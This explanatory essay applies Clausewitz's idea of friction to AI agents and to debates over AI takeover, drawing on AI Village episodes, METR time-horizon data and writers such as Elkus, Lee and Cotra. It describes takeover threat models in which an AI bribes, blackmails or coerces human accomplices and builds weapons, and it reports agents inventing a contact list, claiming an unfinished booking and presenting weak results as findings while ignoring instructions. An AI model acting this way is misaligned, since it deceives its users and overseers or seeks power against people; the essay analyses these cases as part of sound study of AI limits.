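# Friction and the failures of capable AI agents in messy work

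## What friction means in war and what it could mean for an AI agent

In military theory, friction is the combined effect of many small, mostly unforeseen difficulties that make a plan harder to carry out than it looks. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) introduced the term to describe the difference between war on paper and war as armies fight it. Writers on software and artificial intelligence have since borrowed it.

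Their interest comes from a puzzle about AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, software or a robot body and reading the results. The models can solve very hard problems when someone states the problem exactly and can check the answer, yet agents still fail at long, untidy jobs that an ordinary office worker would manage. Friction is a possible explanation because these jobs have many parts, and although none of them is hard, some go slightly wrong. There are disputes over how long friction will keep limiting agents as the models improve, and over whether it protects people from agents that could harm them.

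### Clausewitz's chapter

Clausewitz first used the word "friction" for trouble inside his own army. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 1996) traces it to a letter that Clausewitz wrote on 29 September 1806 to his future wife, Marie von Brühl. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Clausewitz complained that his mentor Gerhard von Scharnhorst, one of the chiefs of staff, was wearing himself out fighting other people's opinions. About two weeks later, Napoleon's forces shattered the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. By 1811 Clausewitz had added chance to the idea, and it became a central theme of *On War*, published in 1832, after his death. Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works* dates the American war colleges' adoption of the book as a key text to between 1976 and 1981.

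In the chapter on friction in *On War*, Clausewitz writes that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." His main example is an ordinary journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to cover the last two stages of the day's trip, four or five leagues on the high road with post-horses (fresh horses for hire at inns along the route). At the second-to-last station there are no horses, or only bad ones. The country turns hilly, the roads are poor, night falls, and the traveller is glad to reach the next station and find a miserable bed there.

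Olivia Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, retells Clausewitz's story of a traveller as an airline trip. The plane arrives late from its previous airport and goes to a different gate. Maintenance delays it further, and the airline cancels the flight because the crew has reached the limit on its working hours. Several small delays together crossed a fixed limit, so Garard's traveller never leaves, whereas Clausewitz's arrives late and tired.

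Clausewitz points out that an army, though it looks like a simple machine, is made up of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Friction occurs throughout an army, whereas in a real machine it is limited to a few points that an engineer can find and oil. Chance also plays a part everywhere. Fog keeps a report from reaching the general, or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and the battalion arrives too late.

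Clausewitz compares action in war to movement in a "resistant medium" such as water, where even walking is hard. He likens a good theorist to a swimming teacher who has pupils practise their strokes on dry land, which looks ridiculous to anyone who forgets that the strokes are meant for water. A theorist who has never been in the water can teach people only how to walk. The main remedy for friction is experience, which gives an officer a habit of judgement that books cannot. An iron will can also overcome the obstacles, but it wears down the army too.

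Planning is a dominant theme of *On War*. For Clausewitz, a good planner tries to predict the enemy's responses and build them into the plan, and the gifted commander is above all the person who can carry a plan through in spite of friction. Friction in his sense presupposes a plan worth executing, though readers often take it to mean that plans are worthless in war. The famous warning that no plan survives contact with the enemy goes back to an 1871 essay by Helmuth von Moltke, not to Clausewitz.

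### Watts's list and relative friction

*On War* contains two short lists of the causes of friction, which do not quite match. The revised edition of *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) reconciles them and adds causes from elsewhere in *On War*, for a total of eight: danger, physical exertion, uncertain information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of the enemy, and disconnects between ends and means.

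Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, argued against colleagues who expected sensors and networks to clear the fog of war. His test case was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned stealth strikes. On the third day, crews of another bomber type turned back because they could not find their refuelling tankers. Commanders sent aircraft higher to escape anti-aircraft fire, which made unguided bombs much less accurate. Watts judged that the winning coalition met about as much friction as the Germans had in France in 1940.

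The coalition still won easily, because the Iraqis suffered far worse friction. They lost 33 aircraft in air combat and shot down at most one. Watts's main claim, which he draws from this, is that the difference between the two sides' levels of friction is what matters from moment to moment in combat. Better technology can shift that difference in one side's favor, but it does not eliminate friction, which will "simply balloon" somewhere else when technology reduces it in one place. Nikolas Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, reaches a similar view of newer sensors, networks and autonomous weapons. They appear to reduce some kinds of friction and amplify others, and they may add new ones.

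Writers disagree about whether friction can be used against an enemy. John Boyd, a fighter pilot and theorist, complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz never thought of magnifying the other side's friction. Garard answers that an opponent can create conditions that produce more friction, but friction itself is only the relation between one's own plans and one's own actions. The difficulty of measuring friction is a more serious weakness. Watts concedes that no universal measure exists and doubts that one is possible. He suggests two rough indicators, the time each side needs to decide and the number of workable options it has left. His comparison of 1991 with 1940 is therefore an informed historical judgement that nobody could check against a number.

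Watts also reduces his eight causes to three: human physical and mental limits, the scattering of information across places and times, and the tendency of small differences in combat to grow into large ones. He argues that the presence of humans alone seems enough to make friction impossible to eliminate.

### From armies to agents

An AI model on its own takes in text or images and produces a response. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its loop of actions. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare agents. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that any such test measures the model and the harness together. Engineers at Anthropic found that the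 design of the harness substantially affects long coding jobs.

The same guide separates the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Because an agent changes its surroundings as it works, a mistake at one step can spread to later ones.

Most of the causes of friction in war have a counterpart in this kind of work. The examples from war below come from Watts.

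| Cause | Example from war | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Pilots about to lose a dogfight freeze at the controls | None |
| Physical exertion | Troops falter after about four days of continuous operations | No bodily exhaustion, though limited memory has a partly similar effect |
| Uncertain information | Gaps in intelligence about targets | Stale calendars, misleading listings, faulty notes from earlier steps |
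| Resistance within one's own forces | Bombers that cannot find their tankers | Tools that break, other agents that pass on errors, people who do not reply |
| Chance | Cloud over Baghdad | An outage, a cancellation, a stroke of luck |
| Physical and political limits | Nuclear weapons that served no useful end in the Cold War | Budgets, permissions, opening hours |
| The enemy's unpredictability | Airborne radar that caught Iraqi brigades moving at night | Fraudsters and hostile users |
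| Disconnect between ends and means | Body counts as a measure of progress in Vietnam | Unclear goals and misleading signs of completion |

Fear and bodily exhaustion don't apply to an AI agent, so neither does the part of Watts's argument that rests on human nature. His other two causes still apply. A venue manager still knows things that the website omits, and a small mistake can still grow into a larger problem.

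For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to fatigue is the loss of information from memory. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents with their own computers pursue shared goals. After 40 actions, an agent must decide what to write into its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarises it. The summary keeps a conclusion such as "I checked the document thoroughly" but drops the doubts that went with it. Other agents then copy the conclusion and build on it.

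Kozobarich also describes agents losing sight of their goal. The Village's agents gained access to a service for hiring people to do physical tasks, and they settled on a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had expanded it into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, sensor data and an analytics dashboard, with each addition making sense given the one before.

Watts's idea of relative friction applies less well to agents, because most office work has no enemy. A person who wants a room for a party cares whether the agent finds one in time, and perhaps whether a human assistant would have done better. The comparison between two sides does matter when there is an opponent, as in fraud or an attack on a computer network.

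### Booking a venue

Suppose a company asks an agent on Monday to reserve a room for sixty people for an evening next month, with the deposit due by Friday. The agent finds a hall whose online calendar shows the evening as free. But the hall's manager has already taken a booking by telephone and forgotten to update the calendar, so the agent learns only on Wednesday that it needs another hall.

The second hall has just changed its web form. The agent follows notes from an earlier visit and enters the number of guests in the box that is now for the finishing time. The site shows a thank-you page but doesn't save the reservation. The agent emails the hall to ask how to pay the deposit, but the person who reads that inbox is away until Monday. On Friday the agent reports that it has booked the room and is waiting for payment details.

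Any one of these troubles alone would have done little harm. If the calendar had been accurate, the agent would have filled in a form on Monday and had four days to discover a fault. A prompt reply would have told it that no reservation had arrived. Hillel Wayne argues in *Software Friction*, which applies Clausewitz's idea to programming teams, that two setbacks are more than twice as bad as one, because a system that has already adjusted to the first copes less well with the second. The agent needed recovery, which means noticing an error during a run and undoing its effects before the run ends. It could have done this by checking the hall's list of reservations on Thursday.

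Real agents have met most of these troubles. In May 2025 the agents of the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four agents took part, running for two hours a day. The fullest chronology is AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an AI-written summary with a warning about possible inaccuracies. One public hall in San Francisco required an application 30 days ahead. A free library room in Oakland turned out to close at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, but the party was to start at 7. The agents made several sign-up forms that the public could not open. They also spent hours looking for a nonexistent list of 93 contacts, which one agent had apparently invented and the others had recorded in their memories.

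A human organiser finally told the agents to stop looking at venues and pick a public park. About 25 people came, and a volunteer hosted the evening. While the agents discussed how to order pizza, a stranger from a nearby group handed over two pizzas. The models in that experiment are now far out of date, so the episode shows the kinds of trouble an agent meets but not how often current agents fail.

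Newer agents can make bookings and payments themselves, but the conditions they work in are no tidier. *AI can plan your dream event* (Kimmylea Konsel-Taylor, 2026) warns that a resort's photographs may hide that half the property is under construction. It also notes that the European Commission began investigating Booking.com in October 2026 over seemingly fake listings. With such listings, an agent can face an opponent even in an ordinary booking. British restaurants are struggling to handle automated reservation requests, according to *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026), just as Meta launches its personal agent, Muse, in Britain.

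### What friction leaves out

An agent may fail because it lacks the ability to do some part of the job. The agent in the invented booking could read calendars, fill in forms and write emails, so its failure came from friction. The real party is harder to classify, because one of the Village's models had what looks like a missing skill. It kept typing web addresses from memory and getting them wrong until users taught it to paste them, and then it struggled with pasting. Researchers can often tell a missing ability from friction by running the same task many times, since an agent without the ability should fail every time. Anthropic warns, though, that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken, so researchers also have to check the test.

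Wrong goals are also a different problem from friction. Suppose the company wants a pleasant evening, but the agent looks for the lowest price and books a windowless basement without difficulty. Smoother execution would not have helped, because the agent had the wrong aim. Unclear goals are closer to friction, because an agent with the right aim can still lose time or drift while it works out what its user meant. Watts's eighth cause covers both wrong and unclear goals, so it needs to be applied with care.

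Slow adoption by organisations is easily confused with friction, because both delay the effects of AI. Falltide's essay *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs* begins with Clausewitz's traveller and then treats them as the same thing. It argues that office work consists largely of exceptions, which workers handle by working around a system when it breaks down. This is friction in carrying out the work, and an agent would meet the same exceptions. The essay also argues that companies keep their data in old, patched-together systems because hiring people to cope with them costs less than replacing the systems. This slows adoption, since even a flawless agent would have to wait for such a company to give it access.

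*AI & Humans* (2026) also mixes failures in execution or ability with problems that may come from choosing the wrong task. It reports that managers who add agents to their teams may find that the agents ignore instructions or waste resources on tasks that simpler software could do, and that many leaders struggle to get any benefit. Ignoring instructions is a failure in execution or ability. The lack of benefit might instead come from a manager's choice of task, in which case a better choice could fix it quickly with the same agent.

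### The objection that friction explains everything

Friction is a broad concept if it includes fog, fatigue, politics and broken web forms. Watts reports that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, read a draft in 1995 and objected that the concept covered too much of war to be a precise tool for analysing any of it. Watts offered his shorter list of three causes partly in reply, but left open whether it would be more useful.

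The complaint is more serious for agents. If every failed run counts as friction and every successful run counts as friction overcome, no result could be evidence against the idea, and "the agent failed because of friction" means only that the agent failed. The concept is useful only if it predicts things that other explanations do not.

If friction causes an agent's failures, they should be scattered across easy steps and occur in different places on different runs, whereas failures caused by a missing ability should cluster at the steps that need it. Friction should also make the agent's reliability, meaning how often it succeeds when it repeats the same or a similar task, fall well short of its best performance.

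Agents should also fail more often on longer tasks, which give more chances for something to go wrong. Researchers measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which they predict it will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. The related hazard rate is the chance that the agent fails in the next moment of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far. If each setback uses up slack, as Wayne suggests, the hazard rate should rise during a run unless the agent recovers.

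Messiness means the features of real work that tidy tests leave out, such as unclear goals, missing information, other people, changing conditions and no automatic check of success. If the friction account is right, messier work should produce more failures even when the hardest step stays the same. Wayne's remedies for human teams, such as spare time, backups and shorter stages, should also help agents without any change to the model. A well-timed intervention, where a person has to correct, restart or take over from an agent, should rescue a long job with little effort, as the order to use a park apparently did.

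Some findings would count against the idea that friction explains why capable agents fail. If a single recurring weakness caused most failures, engineers could identify it and work on it, and the concept of friction would add nothing. If agents did as badly on tidy tasks as on messy ones of the same length and difficulty, the small troubles of real work could not be causing the failures.

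## The case that friction is a lasting limit on capable AI

Several writers expect friction to keep limiting AI even if models become much more intelligent than people. Some are writing about office work, while others are responding to predictions that a superintelligent AI, one better than the best humans at almost everything, could take over the world or kill everyone. Both groups give largely the same reason, which is that acting in the world requires other people's cooperation, local knowledge and physical effort, and intelligence alone does not provide these.

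### An AI that depends on people

In the summer of 2023, Adam Elkus applied Clausewitz to stories of AI takeover in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in The New Atlantis. It starts from a scenario that the science writer Stuart Ritchie used to show how an AI without a body could be dangerous. The AI bribes, blackmails and persuades people over the internet until it has accomplices in positions of trust, including officers with access to nuclear weapons. Elkus points out that this AI cannot do anything physical without an accomplice or some external machine.

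Elkus compares the position of an AI working through accomplices with that of Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret. Putin needed intelligence from his secret services' networks in Ukraine, collaborators to help once the invasion began, and unrest to weaken the government from within. But informants, spies and senior officers all had reasons to pass good news upwards, and nobody had the power to contradict him, so he heard what he wanted to hear. A planner who is cut off from events, as the AI would be, will probably discover such deception too late.

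Elkus then turns to people in general, whose interests differ from the planner's and who sometimes act against their own. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trick their management software into raising prices. Much of the digital economy runs on fake users and fake clicks, so an AI that studied people through this data would partly be studying fraud. During the Covid-19 pandemic, public health bodies with vast expertise and computing power could not get the American public to wear masks. Elkus argues that officials had to design the best policy and also predict and control how the public would react to it, which policymakers have rarely been good at.

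In AI takeover stories, Elkus writes, "it is only human beings that encounter friction". Human greed and vanity only ever help the AI. Elkus suggests a black comedy in which an AI simulates its conquest of humanity and finds that swindlers cheat it, its data is bogus and local residents block its building plans. The AI still wants to conquer humanity, but decides to start with the smaller aim of acquiring a social media company.

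Elkus concedes that these objections do not "decisively refute" the stories and that nobody should dismiss the fear behind them. The argument leaves room for a takeover. The mask campaign needed most of the public to comply, but Ritchie's plotter needs only a few well-placed accomplices and can tolerate many refusals. Watts's idea of relative friction also implies that a plotting AI could meet plenty of friction and still win, as the coalition did in 1991, if the people trying to stop it met more. Elkus does not show that those people would meet less friction than the AI, but the essay gives a partial answer, which is that they would have powerful AI systems of their own.

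The point about corrupted information is stronger. Unlike Putin's subordinates, the agents of the AI Village had no careers to protect, but they still filled one another's memories with a list of 93 contacts that did not exist.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written at length about self-driving cars, rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI would have a special power of persuasion. Replying to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argues that people are easiest to persuade in person and by someone they already trust, whereas an AI "starts off with no friends". One reader objected that large organisations often fall for phishing. Lee's claim is only that an AI would not find helpers much faster than a human could. If a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would probably notice and tell them to stop answering.

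### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The Falltide essay on white-collar jobs reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary work. It distinguishes a task, a defined unit of work, from a job, a system of processes. Summarising a long text is a task. The job also includes knowing who needs the summary, why, and where it should go. The essay expects AI to disrupt fields that sell a clearly defined product, such as illustration. In most other fields, it expects AI to become a set of tools that people operate, because companies' patched-together systems and constant exceptions call for human judgement. To replace an office worker, an AI would have to recognise exceptions and mistakes, fix them, and work well enough not to need constant supervision. The essay says training could "maybe" achieve this.

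Part of this argument is out of date, because the essay describes models that summarise text and generate images on request, and agents can now also do much of the surrounding work, such as finding the files and sending the result to the right person. Its condition about supervision is still a good test, since researchers can count how often a person has to step in.

Exceptions are hard to handle partly because they require knowledge that, as Lee notes, is scattered among many people in an organisation or industry. He adds that some of it is tacit, meaning that workers could not put it into words. His best example comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because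 thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, replies that companies will train AI on this hidden knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that future AI may be intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and then work it out by trial and error. Both replies accept that the knowledge has to come from practice, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much practice a very capable AI would need.

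### What a takeover would have to build

Lee's original argument against an AI takeover was that a rogue AI would start without the physical resources it needed. Intelligence would help a would-be conqueror, he wrote in Understanding AI, but "you can’t control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth".

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had suggested that a large population of AI systems could develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. In a reply to a reader, Lee imagines giving the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asks what it would do next. Lee argues that in most rich countries a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The skilled workers who build killer robots will realise what they are making, and some will report it. The AI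 could avoid neighbours by building on a deserted island, but it would first have to build ports and airports there, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy weapons that a global war requires. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he cannot.

Money and patience also cannot remove the need for physical tests. Lee says a million AI models thinking a hundred times faster than people could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and launch it. Simulations rely on simplifying assumptions, which engineers check against real tests. A supplier may also send a part that does not match its specification. A reader replied that architects can get a new skyscraper design right the first time, without trial and error, because they have past data. This is a fair point for fields with a long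 record of data, but it applies less to a new kind of weapon.

Two essays from November 2026 make related arguments. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that a superintelligent AI with harmful goals is possible but criticizes *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which such an AI kills humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. Kaveh complains that such stories devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. In Kaveh's view, they treat the world as a chessboard, where the stronger player is sure to find a way to win. Kaveh argues that in the physical world, hauling materials across the globe takes a long time, and someone may notice the preparations for a coordinated attack.

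Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, describes the difference in terms of feedback. An agent that compiles a program gets detailed error messages within milliseconds, but one that pays a contractor to order a protein from a laboratory waits far longer to learn whether the idea worked. Quinn contrasts an intelligence that could design nanotechnology correctly at the first attempt, as fast takeover stories assume, with one that would need a lot of trial and error.

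Cotra and Lee have put numbers on part of this disagreement by forecasting "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that controls enough mines, factories, power stations and robots to maintain itself and grow without human labour. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. Cotra says an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency before it could cause full human extinction, so the two agree that physical capacity matters but disagree about how soon AI could acquire it.

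Lee's long estimate comes largely from watching robots reach the market. About six years before the debate, he reported on a company whose small delivery robots worked well on a university campus and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots have not spread that far. Lee suspects that poor reliability, repair costs, maintenance labour and thin profits together slowed their spread. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks. These people would have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole, so an AI could not replace them with a small group in one place. Lee says a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoid robots would change his mind.

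He also concedes that an AI could in theory run a whole society at least a decade before robots can do everything, by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He guesses that this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra worries more about the point when an AI would need only thousands or hundreds, because it might then find enough helpers through coercion or sympathy.

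Only some of this is friction in Clausewitz's sense, since a sensible plan would already allow years for building a factory. Even an AI that executed every step perfectly would need time for transport and construction. Friction adds to that time, because a plan with more sites, suppliers and workers has more places where a permit can be late or a part can fail. The logistics argument therefore combines friction with the time the work would take anyway.

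Physical obstacles offer much less protection if people give AI control of key infrastructure themselves. When one reader described AI systems gradually taking charge of communications and weapons while humans fought among themselves, Lee agreed that this would be dangerous. He recommends not giving AI control of weapons or other key infrastructure. Physical obstacles also offer little protection against smaller harms, some of which agents have already caused.

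### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they predict that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society as a whole more than progress in capabilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues explain their position with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Defenders of existing professions and institutions see the bottlenecks clearly but want technology to fit around them.

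Medicine is their main example. An enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic may answer that AI can speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask whether computer simulation or regulatory reform could make testing faster. On their view, then, people can loosen many of the limits on AI if they choose to, which is a more modest claim than saying friction is permanent, and easier to defend.

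Most of this concerns adoption. A drug-discovery agent that never made a mistake would still have to wait for clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and the spread of that use through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. Friction in execution matters most when a developer tries to turn a capable model into a dependable product, and much of the later delay would occur even with perfect agents.

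Kapoor and colleagues do make one claim about execution, that there is "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They plan to test agents regularly on long, messy work. Their first evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, more credit for computing, and access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

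The agents did all the engineering without human help, but human reviewers firmly rejected both papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unused. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a strict page limit, so neither paper met the conference's technical requirements. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, reproduced nearly all of these failures.

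The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The result may not hold for long, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The failures only partly fit friction. Friction should produce different failures on different runs, but here the same weaknesses appeared with both questions and both models. Poor judgement about what makes research good enough looks more like a missing ability, which better training might supply. Forgotten instructions are closer to friction, because each lapse was minor and the agents could have followed the rules. The failure to abandon a bad approach shows weak recovery. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents do worse on open-ended work, but it gives weaker support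 for friction as the reason.

### The shared argument

These writers do not all accept every step below, but together their arguments come to this:

1. Large undertakings, from running an office to seizing power, involve many steps that depend on people, organisations or physical things. This is an empirical claim. It does not depend on today's level of AI, though it would weaken if machines ran more of the economy.
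2. Some of the information needed for those steps is scattered, unwritten, out of date or false. This is also empirical, and it describes the world, whatever the planner's abilities.
3. Intelligence cannot replace all the missing information, so a planner has to spend time on tests, questions and practice. This is partly a matter of logic, since no amount of reasoning can reveal a fact that has left no trace in the planner's evidence. How much a far more capable AI could infer is an empirical question.
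4. Agents handle surprises badly enough that they need people to help them. This is empirical and depends on AI being about as capable as today's.
5. People and organisations change slowly, and some of them resist. This is empirical. It depends less on AI's abilities than on what people choose to do, although more useful AI would give them stronger reasons to change.
6. In the case of a takeover, people would notice the attempt and stop it in time. This is empirical and depends heavily on AI being about as capable as today's, because a more capable AI could hide its preparations better and would need fewer helpers.

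On this view, AI will change the world more slowly, and with more setbacks, than its results on well-defined problems suggest. An AI takeover would also be harder than stories about one imply.

Today's agents handle surprises badly, which for now supports the view that friction is a lasting limit, but better models could remove that weakness. If friction does last, the main reason is that some knowledge comes only from contact with the world. This guarantees some delay, but the length depends on how much trial and error each field demands. An AI might fail three times at getting a chip factory running and still succeed on the fourth attempt. Quinn complains that philosophers of science have made little progress in measuring how fields differ in the trial and error they require.

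## The case that friction fades as agents improve

People who expect friction to fade can accept that real work is full of outdated calendars, late replies and unwritten knowledge. They argue that agents can learn to cope with these problems and are learning faster than any army or office could.

### Experience that copies share

Clausewitz's main remedy for friction was experience, which implies that people can learn to cope with it. The skill is hard to pass on, because an officer acquires it over years of campaigning and takes most of it with him when he retires. *On War* recommends that an army at peace hire a few foreign officers who have seen combat, since even a small number will influence the rest. An AI company can spread experience much more thoroughly, because once a model has learned in training to deal with a broken tool, every copy of it has that skill.

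The usual way to improve agents is reinforcement learning. A company has a model attempt a problem many times, checks the results automatically, and adjusts the model to make the behavior that led to success more likely. The problems can include faulty web forms and missing files. An agent could practice booking thousands of imaginary venues and learn to check that the reservation exists instead of trusting the thank-you page.

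The best support for this argument comes from late 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 almost everyone found agents too unreliable to use. Many in the industry thought agents had to become a hundred times more reliable, or learn continually on the job as people do, before they could do significant work. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, he compared agents to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning during those two months. He argues that more data, computing power and reinforcement learning made mistakes at each step rare enough that programmers could save time by delegating well-specified tasks.

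Simulated training is limited because its designers can include only the difficulties they foresee, and friction consists mostly of unforeseen ones. Clausewitz called peacetime manoeuvres a feeble substitute for war, but he thought an army whose exercises included some friction would have an advantage over one that only drilled. An agent could likewise learn general habits, such as checking outcomes and keeping a fallback, in a simulation that gets many details wrong.

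A lack of feedback is harder to overcome. According to Wiblin, the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest seems to be how much feedback a task gives on whether an attempt is working. Software gives plenty, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Training should therefore help most with friction from broken tools and confusing forms, and least with friction from unclear goals and other people.

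Copies of an agent also share its blind spots. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would fail all six on only about one task in 64, so the copies clearly tended to fail on the same tasks.

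Friction seems to explain failures only on the third of tasks where GPT-5's results varied from run to run. The tasks it never solved probably required something it could not do. So on tidy tasks, friction may explain a smaller share of failures than people assume. A company that discovers a blind spot shared by every copy of a model can at least correct it in all of them at once.

### What forecasters got wrong

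In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, but Cotra suspected that growth had recently become faster.

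Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

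Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, since METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had guessed the human completion time instead of measuring it. METR also needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate its horizon, and Understanding AI notes that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest problems in the set. Cotra put more weight on the model's results on 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Friction would lead one to expect this gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably.

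By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess, although horizons this long are hard to measure.

Other measurements also point to faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a separate set of machine-learning problems, using a language model's guesses of how long people would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons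 could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The newest models are well past the easier range, which makes their recent gains more impressive.

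The faster growth probably came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which gave a reason to expect it to end. Reinforcement learning at first used only a small part of companies' training compute, so they could increase it many times over at little extra cost. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. After about 2030, continuing to expand the total at the same rate would cost trillions of dollars. On this reasoning, growth would slow during 2026 and return to the older pace of one doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the older pace would have.

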